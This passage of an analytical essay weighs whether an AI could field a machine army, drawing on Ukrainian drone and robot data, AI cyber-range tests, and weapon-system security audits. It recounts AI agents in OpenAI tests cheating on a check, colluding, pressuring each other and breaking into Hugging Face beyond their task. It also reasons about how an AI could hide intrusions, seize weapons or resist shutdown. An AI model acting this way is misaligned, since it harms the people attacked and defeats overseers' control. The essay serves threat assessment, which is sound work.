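The two men disagree mainly about whether these faults would hold back automation. Scharre worries that an army could feel forced to hand decisions to machines if its enemy's machines decided badly but faster. Speed might make up for poor decisions in a battle between missiles or drones, where the side that fires second may already have lost its weapons. Speed is much less useful against guerrillas, because an occupier who quickly acts on the wrong name kills a bystander and warns the fighter.

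### Wind, disguises and batteries

Because of rain, the commanders spent one whole day of OFFSET shifts in a hotel conference room, using only simulated vehicles. On another day the wind gusted to 28 miles an hour, and some of the drones fell almost as soon as the mission began. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted them further than their software allowed. These were old hobby drones costing about $750 each. Sturdier aircraft would have coped, but they cost more, and the case for winning by numbers depends on cheap aircraft.

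The vehicles at Fort Campbell could easily recognise the tags, but real enemies would try to be hard to recognise. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. Newer software would probably detect Marines under a box. An AI could quickly train all its machines to recognise each trick, but people would keep inventing new ones, and the AI would have to survive the first use of each.

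The exercises also left out most of the work of replacing lost machines. When an "enemy" at Fort Campbell disabled a drone, it flew back to the launch area and landed, and a person with a Bluetooth device walked past and revived it. In a war, someone would have had to build another. Undamaged drones also needed frequent battery changes, because each charge lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Keeping 80 drones in the air for three hours would use between 720 and 1,440 charged batteries. Changing batteries is among the easier servicing jobs to automate, but the team had not automated it.

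Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code over the X-62A's 21 test flights. An AI might be able to do that work, but mechanics also had to maintain the aircraft between flights.

None of the tests lasted long enough for parts to wear out or for an opponent to study the machines and return with a new way to counter them. A drone race lasts a minute or two, and the longest shift at Fort Campbell lasted three and a half hours. The people running the swarm averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, to make those shifts possible.

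## How far machines have replaced soldiers in Ukraine

In Ukraine, two armies have spent years destroying each other's machines and finding new ways to stop them, under conditions no exercise could reproduce. Drones now cause most of the casualties on both sides, and ground robots carry much of the ammunition and food to the front. People still operate nearly all of these machines, so how far the machines have replaced soldiers depends on how much human labour they have saved.

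### What the casualty counts are worth

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). The ministry's figure for September was 32,739. The Ukrainian General Staff put all Russian casualties that month at 46,230, so by these figures drones caused about 70% of them (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026).

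That percentage combines two different kinds of count. Soldiers record each drone strike on video in Delta, the army's battlefield data system, and Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, verifies it. The General Staff's total is an estimate. If it is too high, the drones' real share is above 70%. But units earn points for verified hits and spend them on more drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim doubtful cases. They can also take credit for soldiers whom a shell had already wounded. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian FPV team, wrote in *War on the Rocks* in 2025 that many of his team's strikes were on targets another weapon had already hit. (An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone whose pilot sees through its camera.)

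Ukrainian sources also disagree about how many of these casualties die. The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, reported hitting 20,025 Russians in November and killing 7,354 of them, or 37% (UA.News, *New Record*, 2026). Commanders quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* said up to 70% of Russian casualties are killed. Drone footage may not show whether a soldier who reaches cover after being hit survives.

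Moscow publishes no full casualty figures, but in November 2026 journalists reported on a database that hackers had taken from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Mediazona compared it with its own list of named dead soldiers and judged it genuine. Its report, *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026), puts the number of Russian soldiers killed by the end of September at 490,000 or more. President Zelensky had claimed in July that Russia had lost more than 1.5 million killed or wounded. The wounded usually outnumber the dead by at least two to one, so the leak makes his total believable.

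The leak is much less useful for checking the drones' share of deaths. Meduza's *Blasts and shrapnel account for 92% of recorded Russian military deaths* (2026) includes shells and mines in that 92%, and the records go back to 2022, when artillery caused a far larger share of deaths. The leak does show that soldiers in this war rarely kill each other with rifles, since gunshots caused less than 2% of the recorded deaths.

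Estimates of equipment losses are older. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, wrote in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. Since then, drones have kept much of the equipment away from the front. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that the "kill zone", the strip where drones can quickly find and hit anything that moves, reached 20 kilometres, and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

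### The people behind one FPV strike

An FPV strike usually starts with a surveillance drone. Its crew watches the front, finds a target and sends the video to a command post, where an officer decides whether to attack. A technician attaches the battery and explosive charge to the FPV drone. The pilot puts on goggles and flies it, often beside a second person who reads the map and talks to the surveillance crew. In the last few seconds, the pilot steers the drone into the target by eye. The surveillance crew then checks the result, and someone uploads the video to collect the points.

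Perhaps half a dozen people take part in an FPV drone strike, not counting those who drove the drones and charges to the crew. Electronics keep the drone level, but people still plan the attack, keep the crew supplied, prepare the drone, authorise the strike, and pilot and aim the drone. The drone is destroyed even when it succeeds, so the crew needs a new one for every attempt.

Many drone attacks fail. Watling and Reynolds reported that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43% of its flights. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions that the team had to call off before launch.

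### Terminal guidance

Jamming causes many of these failures. A jammer mounted on a vehicle is strongest nearby, and hills or buildings often block the radio signal once the drone descends. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video feed near the end of the flight, when he needs it most.

Terminal guidance software takes over the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such software had raised hit rates from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

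At a hit rate of 15%, a crew needs almost seven drones for each hit, and at 75% it needs fewer than one and a half. The crew therefore does about a fifth as much flying and preparation per hit, although the software takes over only the last few seconds of each flight. A good crew would gain less, and Jajcay's team, which had a hit rate of 43%, would have needed a little over half as many flights with the software. Bondar's figures don't come from a controlled trial, and the first units to receive the software may have been better trained or may have attacked easier targets.

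Choosing a target is a separate capability from terminal guidance. A drone with this capability uses software to compare camera images with the vehicles or people it has been trained to recognise, and can attack something that no human has seen. At least two such drones have reportedly been used in this war. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had attacked targets without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets itself.

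The evidence for the first case comes from a manufacturer, and the evidence for the second comes from the opposing side. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a capable computer, but not whether a pilot was controlling it on its last flight. Lethal autonomous drones have probably reached the front, but Ukraine's monthly casualty figures don't show how much of the killing they do. A drone that finds its own targets can replace the pilot and perhaps the surveillance crew, but people still have to arm and launch it.

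### Robots on the supply run

The kill zone has made driving to the front so dangerous that both armies send ground robots instead. These are mostly low, battery-powered carts that take ammunition, water and food forward and sometimes bring wounded soldiers back. In Ukraine, the number of military units using them rose from 117 in January 2026 to 230 by early June, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026).

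The table combines drone casualty figures published by ArmyInform with robot mission figures from 24tv.ua's *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026). Both sets come from Ukraine's defence ministry.

| 2026 | Russians killed or wounded by drones | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|---|
| January | 29,572 | 7,511 |
| February | 26,204 | 7,960 |
| March | 33,989 | 9,072 |
| April | 33,961 | 11,028 |
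| May | 30,548 | 14,059 |
| June | 27,072 | 16,663 |
| July | 30,272 | 19,935 |
| August | 29,554 | 25,136 |
| September | 32,739 | 28,491 |
| October | 27,829 (to 25 October) | 31,398 |

Between January and October, the number of robot missions quadrupled, while monthly casualties from drones stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000. Machines took over the work of drivers and porters much faster than their share of the killing grew.

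The vast majority of these missions were simple supply runs, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Ground robots still carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to soldiers quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (2026) reports that Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to Ukraine's armed forces, said only "a very small number" were in combat roles.

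The share of supply work done by robots is less certain. A colonel quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said robots handled 70% of his brigade's front-line logistics. Small Wars Journal puts the share at roughly 80% for the army as a whole, and the ministry wants 100%. These percentages presumably cover only the last stretch to the front. Human drivers can still bring supplies by lorry to where the robots are loaded.

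Ukraine's figures do not show how many robots it loses, because units earn points for successful missions and a robot that blows up on the way out does not add to the total. A commander in one Russian division, who had a strong incentive to exaggerate, told the Russian state news agency TASS that its drone crews had destroyed more than 60 Ukrainian ground robots in November (*Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov*). If 20 divisions, a number chosen only for illustration, each destroyed 60, Ukraine would lose 1,200 robots a month, or one for every 26 missions at October's rate.

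The figures for Russian losses are no clearer. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim to have hit more than 4,000 in 2026 alone, but also a count by its General Staff of 3,213 since 2022. One count may include damaged robots and the other only destroyed ones. Ukraine also said that these losses were forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. An AI without human helpers could not fall back on people in this way if it ran short of robots.

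### The labour behind a supply robot

Focus' *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026) describes a typical ground robot system as the robot, a control station, a signal relay and communications equipment. The operator sees through a camera close to the ground, which makes ditches and mud hard to judge. A surveillance drone often shows the route from above, so the robot may need a drone crew as well as its own.

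A Ukrainian soldier cited by the Lowy Institute said his unit used one robot for 18 trips in a month and drove it for 88.5 hours, or almost five hours a trip. If that were typical, October's 31,398 missions would have taken about 154,000 hours of driving, enough to occupy about 770 operators working 200 hours a month. With four more people per operator to load and repair the robot and fly the drone above it, the total would still be under 4,000 people.

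This estimate leaves out training, waiting and the time lost when a robot gets stuck, but even if the true number were several times higher, it would still be small for an army of around 900,000. Carrying the same loads on foot would take many soldiers, and some of them would be killed. Robots therefore probably save labour on the last stretch of the supply route, as well as moving the remaining work somewhere safer.

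Software is starting to take over the driving too. Soldiers from Khartiia, a Ukrainian National Guard corps, reported in autumn 2026 that a robot had covered nearly 20 kilometres without help from its operator, but they had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. Novynarnia's *Бійці "Ахіллеса" випробували в бою наземні роботи зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) reports that in late August another Ukrainian unit and Tencore tested robots that could judge whether a route was passable, on a combat mission planned to last 17 hours. Both groups claimed a world first. Tencore's developers were still working on robots that could drive without an operator, a radio link or satellite navigation, which an army would need to do without drivers under heavy jamming.

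### Positions without infantry

Robots have also held ground. One armed with a machine gun reportedly guarded a Ukrainian position for about 45 days without infantry having to stay there. This seems to be the episode that Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps described as the country's first fully robotic defence of a position, according to Small Wars Journal. But the robot had a human operator, and a Ukrainian army spokesperson said that there is never enough battery life or ammunition, so somebody had to keep recharging and reloading the robot or replace it.

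In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. The soldiers signalled that they wanted to surrender after machines carrying explosives attacked their position, and drones led them to Ukrainian lines. This worked because the Russians expected Ukrainian soldiers there to accept their surrender. A machine force controlling a population would also need somewhere to take its prisoners and a way to search, feed and guard them.

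Attacking with robots is harder than defending with them, because attacking robots have to cross ground the enemy is watching. In December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only machines. In May 2026, another brigade attacked with three robots, one of which distracted the defenders while another delivered a large explosive charge to their shelter, according to 24tv.ua's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*.

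The largest reported robot assault took place near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, apparently on 28 October 2026. Russian channels claimed that 28 ground robots attacked, 20 with grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives, and that Russian drones stopped them all. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) reports that Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack as of 6 November and that it is unclear whether Ukrainian infantry took part. The number of robots and the result come from the Russian channels, which had an obvious interest in both. If their account is right, the attack took no ground and no Ukrainian infantry died in it.

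Ukraine combined robots with other forces to make gains in the same area. Between September and mid-October, the 3rd Army Corps reported retaking 277 square kilometres in an operation called Vivaldi. Robots fired on Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the fortifications, and large drones carried some robots behind Russian lines. Other units jammed Russian drones, and armoured vehicles advanced. Robots made it less dangerous for people to take the ground, but to hold it afterwards, robots would have had to cover an area far larger than a single machine-gun post.

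### Jamming, cables, nets and fog

Both armies keep finding ways to stop each other's drones, and most of these methods also need people. Jamming is the most common. Drone crews respond by changing radio frequencies, which can make a drone useful again until the enemy jams the new ones.

A more lasting way to prevent jamming is to control the drone through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind it, instead of by radio. Russia used such drones in large numbers before Ukraine did. By early 2025 Russia was using them to attack the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region. Ukraine expanded its own production that year. The fibre can snag or break, and its weight reduces the amount of explosive the drone can carry.

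Optical fibre and terminal guidance both help drones reach their targets despite jamming. Fibre keeps the pilot in control until impact, while terminal guidance makes the pilot unnecessary for the last part of the flight. Jamming therefore doesn't always push armies towards autonomy. 24tv.ua suggests both fibre and AI for ground robots, whose radio links are even less reliable than those of aircraft because hills and plants obstruct the signal.

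Nets over roads, like those in Kherson, catch drones whether a person or software is steering them. The nets are cheap, but people have to put them up and repair them, and a careful pilot may find a gap. Interceptor drones ram other drones and cost far less than anti-aircraft missiles. Ukraine began using them widely in 2025 against the long-range drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Interceptors need their own crews, as well as radars to direct them.

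An army can also suppress enemy drones in one area for long enough to attack. Zoria's *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's assessment that Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached heavily fortified Russian positions near Lyman during Operation Vivaldi without coming under drone attack. If the Russian account of the 28 robots is true, Russia had enough drones in the same sector a month later to defeat a large attack, so Ukraine's advantage there may have lasted only weeks.

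Infantry can also take advantage of bad weather. On 13 November, Russian troops attacked in fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the Unmanned Systems Forces' daily count of Russians hit fell from 688 to 437, or by 36%. It fell even though an attack normally gives drones more people to hit. Other sensors can see through fog better than ordinary cameras, but fitting them to every cheap drone would make the drones more expensive.

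An AI might help its machines cope with a new jamming method by sending them new software. If they needed new hardware, such as a spool of optical fibre or a better sensor, a person or machine would have to make it and fit it.

### Fewer people at the front

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces made up about 2% of the country's military in 2025, according to their commander, Robert Brovdi. That would be around 18,000 people, including those who repair the drones and drive the crews. In September 2026 the branch reported hitting 13,468 Russians, about 41% of the ministry's total for drones. Drone units elsewhere in the armed forces presumably hit the rest.

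If those units needed as many people per hit as the branch, the whole drone workforce would be about 44,000. The true number may well be higher, because those units are less specialised and the branch has probably grown since Brovdi gave his figure. Perhaps a twentieth of Ukraine's military personnel therefore cause most Russian casualties using drones, but they depend on the rest of the army to hold the line, bring supplies and guard the crews.

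Ukraine and Russia are both still adding people to run their machines. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* describes trained operators as a "systemic need", and the army advertises vacancies for them. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January 2026 that Russia had about 80,000 people in its drone forces and planned to roughly double that number that year.

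Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, makes the best argument that machines are replacing people. He expected units that made full use of ground robots to need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80% fewer in the future. His corps has more experience with robots in combat than almost any other unit, but he was making a forecast about a programme he champions. His forecast also covers only infantry at the front, so a unit could meet it with the same total number of soldiers by retraining riflemen as robot operators.

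Neither army seems to have shrunk because of its machines. Russia still sends soldiers into the kill zone. On some parts of the front they survive an average of only 20 to 35 minutes, according to Russian military bloggers' estimates reported in CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026). Russia recruits students, reservists and foreigners to replace them. Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia was prepared to mobilise around 300,000 people in 2026 and as many again in 2027 if needed, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026).

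An army at war has little reason to send people home when a machine takes over their work, because it can use them to fly more drones or fill gaps in the line. The size of the Russian and Ukrainian armies is therefore weak evidence about how few people a machine force could operate with. Evidence from individual tasks suggests that machines have reduced the labour needed to carry a load to the front or hit a soldier, and have moved much of the remaining work several kilometres to the rear.

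An AI with a reliable link could do the screen work of the pilot, the map reader, the surveillance crew and the officer who approves strikes. People would still have to charge the batteries, attach the explosives, free stuck robots and load deliveries. The people who do this today work in small groups, often in cellars and within range of enemy drones. If they stopped, most FPV drones would not take off, and the ground robots would run out of power within a day or so.

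## What cyber attack could and could not do for such a force

Cyber attack could leave an AI with fewer opponents to fight, but it could not charge a drone's battery or pull a robot out of the mud. An AI could use hacking to disable human forces and the infrastructure behind them, take control of machines that people had built, or protect its own systems by finding their flaws first. Disabling a machine is usually easiest because the attacker only has to make it stop, whereas a stolen drone has to keep working and follow the attacker's orders. Protecting a network is hard because one missed flaw can let an attacker in.

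### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that the attacker has already entered. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

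AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines. The earlier version got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

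Neither range had active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

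| Range | What it imitates | Defences | Best result in these reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | a small company | no active defenders | 6 of 10 (newer Mythos Preview) |
| Cooling Tower | a site with industrial controls | no active defenders | 3 of 10 (newer Mythos Preview) |
| Zero Energy | a well-protected research company | automatic protection, nobody responding | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

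GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, which is the figure that made the headlines. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost less than $2 million.

The same article lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections. A setup error also let the models skip part of the work. The network was small and had no real users. The models only had to obtain one administrator's credentials, and did not have to damage anything or stay hidden afterwards.

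On the other hand, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget or a human helper might improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably breach any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

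In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. But none of the three ranges had people looking for the intruder, so these results are weak evidence of how AI would do against a military network that a security team monitors around the clock.

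### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had tried to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. Some of them had tasks that were probably impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal system.

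The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research non-profit METR. One of the three investigators, Ajeya Cotra, devised the stages of adequacy, parity and supremacy. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Many identified the attack as outside their task but took part to help the group.

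The agents organised themselves quite well. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of that work further down. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success, because the results would help the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents nearly out of time and pressed them to volunteer.

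OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one group of AI agents that kept blocking another group's work and ignored its requests to pause. Agents did not consistently question goals that other agents gave them. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An opponent who gained access to such a group's messages might be able to misdirect it.

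The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to the technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary. The attack still failed to achieve its goal. The agents already had the answers to their tasks and were trying to get past a check on how they had found them, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

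Karnofsky assumed that AI systems would coordinate with each other. This incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate without instructions from people, even when their owner has tried to separate them. It is weaker evidence that AIs with conflicting aims would do the same, because the attackers were all trying to pass the same test. Most were also copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

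METR's account also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of it.

The incident involved no weapons or other machines that act on the physical world. The agents copied data and ran programs on servers that Hugging Face's staff and suppliers kept powered and cooled. An AI could still gain a great deal by taking over servers, because it could run more copies of itself on them. But coordinating hundreds of hacking agents is different from keeping hundreds of drones in the air, where a mistake can destroy a drone.

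### Disabling armies and power grids

Russia has attacked Ukraine's computer systems for more than a decade, and those attacks provide the best record of what hacking can do in a war. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours by operating switches manually. A more sophisticated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for roughly an hour. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, some of it to Russian companies.

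Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, uses this conflict to argue that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so an attacker who improves one usually has to give up some of the others. He compares hackers to spies and saboteurs, who also work in secret by turning the enemy's own systems against it. He explains in Lawfare that this takes time because they have to learn how the systems work and find weaknesses. An attacker who hurries knows less about the target, so the attack does less damage or has unintended effects, but taking longer gives the victim more time to discover the intrusion, change the passwords, fix the flaw and remove the malicious software.

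The blackouts took months of preparation and lasted hours. NotPetya did far more damage, but its makers could not confine it to Ukraine. In the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, Maschmeyer draws on five major Russian operations to predict that cyber conflict will have modest strategic value.

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 gave his prediction a harder test. About an hour before it began, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine's army kept fighting. The attack also cut remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. In December 2023, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile network, which had about 24 million customers. Ukrainian officials said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May. Most services returned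 within days, and the attack had no obvious effect on the front. Russia has done much more damage to Ukraine's electricity supply with missiles and drones than with cyber attacks.

This record fits Maschmeyer's theory fairly well, although it covers only known attacks and two countries whose hackers have practiced against each other for years. Healey (2022) objected that the theory's low estimate of what cyber operations can achieve left out several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation that depends on secretly exploiting a system faces the trade-off, and that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If he is right, cyber attack would be least dependable for an AI when people were coming to shut it down.

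### Whether AI loosens the trade-off

AI clearly speeds up learning a network. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day to find its way through one that had no planted weakness. Past operations were also slow partly by choice. War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command often takes weeks or months over operations, even when the technology would let it act within hours, because it inherited an intelligence agency's patient habits. An AI would not have those habits.

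Real attacks have sped up too. The NCSC has recorded several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous hacking tools to get into organisations and disrupt their work, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The tools took minutes to find simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, and did not rely on new flaws. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without much changing attackers' goals.

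There is less evidence that AI improves control. OpenAI's agents were fast but noisy and careless. They generated so much activity that they crashed the system they were using to communicate, and they left stolen data in public places. An AI planning a war would presumably take more care, and a more capable one would be better at it. But this would take time, because the AI would have to watch a system quietly to learn what normal activity looked like. It also could not safely rehearse on the real power station.

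Intensity is harder to judge because few AI-driven attacks have tried to cause physical damage. The worst reported effects so far are interruptions. Some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and Cooling Tower shows that a model can complete a simulated attack of this kind. But when a real control system fails, engineers can often run the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

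AI may change cyber attacks most by increasing their scale. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a state has to choose its targets. An AI could prepare attacks on thousands of networks at once, taking months over each, and launch them all on the same day. This would avoid much of Maschmeyer's problem, because an AI that started early and waited until it was ready would get both high intensity and good control. Engineers who could repair one grid in six hours might need weeks if every grid, telephone network and fuel pipeline in the region failed together.

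Preparing an attack on that scale in secret makes discovery more likely. Suppose each hidden intrusion has a 1% chance of being discovered in any month, independently of the others. The AI would have about a 60% chance of getting through a month undetected with 50 intrusions, but less than a 1% chance with 500. One discovery might not expose the rest, but people would then know that somebody was preparing an attack and would have a sample to search for elsewhere.

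AI therefore seems to reduce the trade-off for an attacker that can plan ahead, but not remove it. A large attack could do terrible harm to civilians and confuse an army for days or weeks. The AI would still need a force ready to act in that time, because the effects wear off as people make repairs and because a cyber attack cannot police a country's streets.

### Taking over weapons

An AI that took control of an army's machines would have the force it needed to exploit the confusion. Whether it could take control depends partly on how secure those machines are, and the public evidence on that is not reassuring.

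The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well Pentagon weapons resist cyber attack in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Pentagon testers had routinely found flaws that could threaten the mission in most of the weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018). In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and controlled it fully within a day. Officials often believed their systems were secure. One agency listed its protections but could not point to any tests showing that they worked, and testers routinely defeated badly installed protections. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation" of systems designed without enough thought for security, as quoted in The Hill's *GAO audit reveals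 cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems*.

In a 2021 follow-up, GAO reported that of the four services it reviewed, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on defining cybersecurity requirements and writing them into contracts. A manufacturer has little reason to provide security that its contract does not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggled to deliver new technology on time and that some of its costliest programmes were falling behind schedule. Delays keep older weapons in service longer, including some from the generation GAO criticised in 2018.

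These audits are good evidence that a capable AI could get into many weapon systems, but much weaker evidence that it could command them. The tests in the 2018 report are at least nine years old, and the Pentagon has had time to fix what they found. The testers also worked on one system at a time, whereas an AI trying to seize a fleet would have to take over many different designs almost simultaneously and keep controlling them through radio links that both sides might jam. It would have to do this before the crews noticed and pulled out the batteries.

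Today's small drones are also difficult targets for hackers. In Ukraine they come from many manufacturers, some fly on optical fibre instead of radio, and most cannot take off until a crew has prepared them. Jets and tanks have crews, who can ignore a false order if they recognise it. Hackers may still do better to fake an order than to seize the machine, at least the first time, because soldiers will carry out an order that looks genuine and then look after the equipment as usual.

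The danger grows as armies buy machines that need fewer people, especially if the machines share software. Using several developers, as Forethought advises, would help. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's machines, all equally good, and an AI takes over one company's share. Under Lanchester's square law, the army's remaining two-thirds would have four times the fighting strength of the AI's third. But if the AI could also disable half of the army's remaining machines, the two sides would be equal. Disabling machines is easier than taking control of them, so an AI might need full control of only a minority of the machines to win.

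### Protecting the AI's own systems

An AI that relied on networked machines would have to keep people out of them. The Hugging Face incident is also useful evidence, because OpenAI eventually had to stop its own agents.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI took the shared system offline for another reason and wiped the message board without understanding what it was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, about eight weeks after its team saw the activity and a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

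Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July they had shut down every version of the experimental model they knew about, and they found one more on 29 July. The agents had broken through a series of technical barriers, but they still ran on OpenAI's computers, which the company could turn off. If the AI had put copies of itself on computers rented under false names, those copies would have been much harder to find.

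A hostile AI could be better than any company at securing its network, since it could constantly check all its software for flaws. But people could use similar models to look for ways in. AISI says defenders already report large gains from using AI to find flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says Anthropic put more than $100 million into a programme to secure important software when it announced Mythos Preview. If the AI had stolen its weapons, they would also still have their old flaws, and the people who designed the weapons would know many of those flaws.

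The AI could reduce the risk by disconnecting its machines from each other, so that an intruder in one could not reach the rest. But the machines could then no longer share sensor data or receive new software within hours.

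## Who would build, power and repair the machines

Even if an AI kept hackers out, it would lose machines every day to gunfire, bad weather and wear. If it could not replace them, it would have to win before it ran short.

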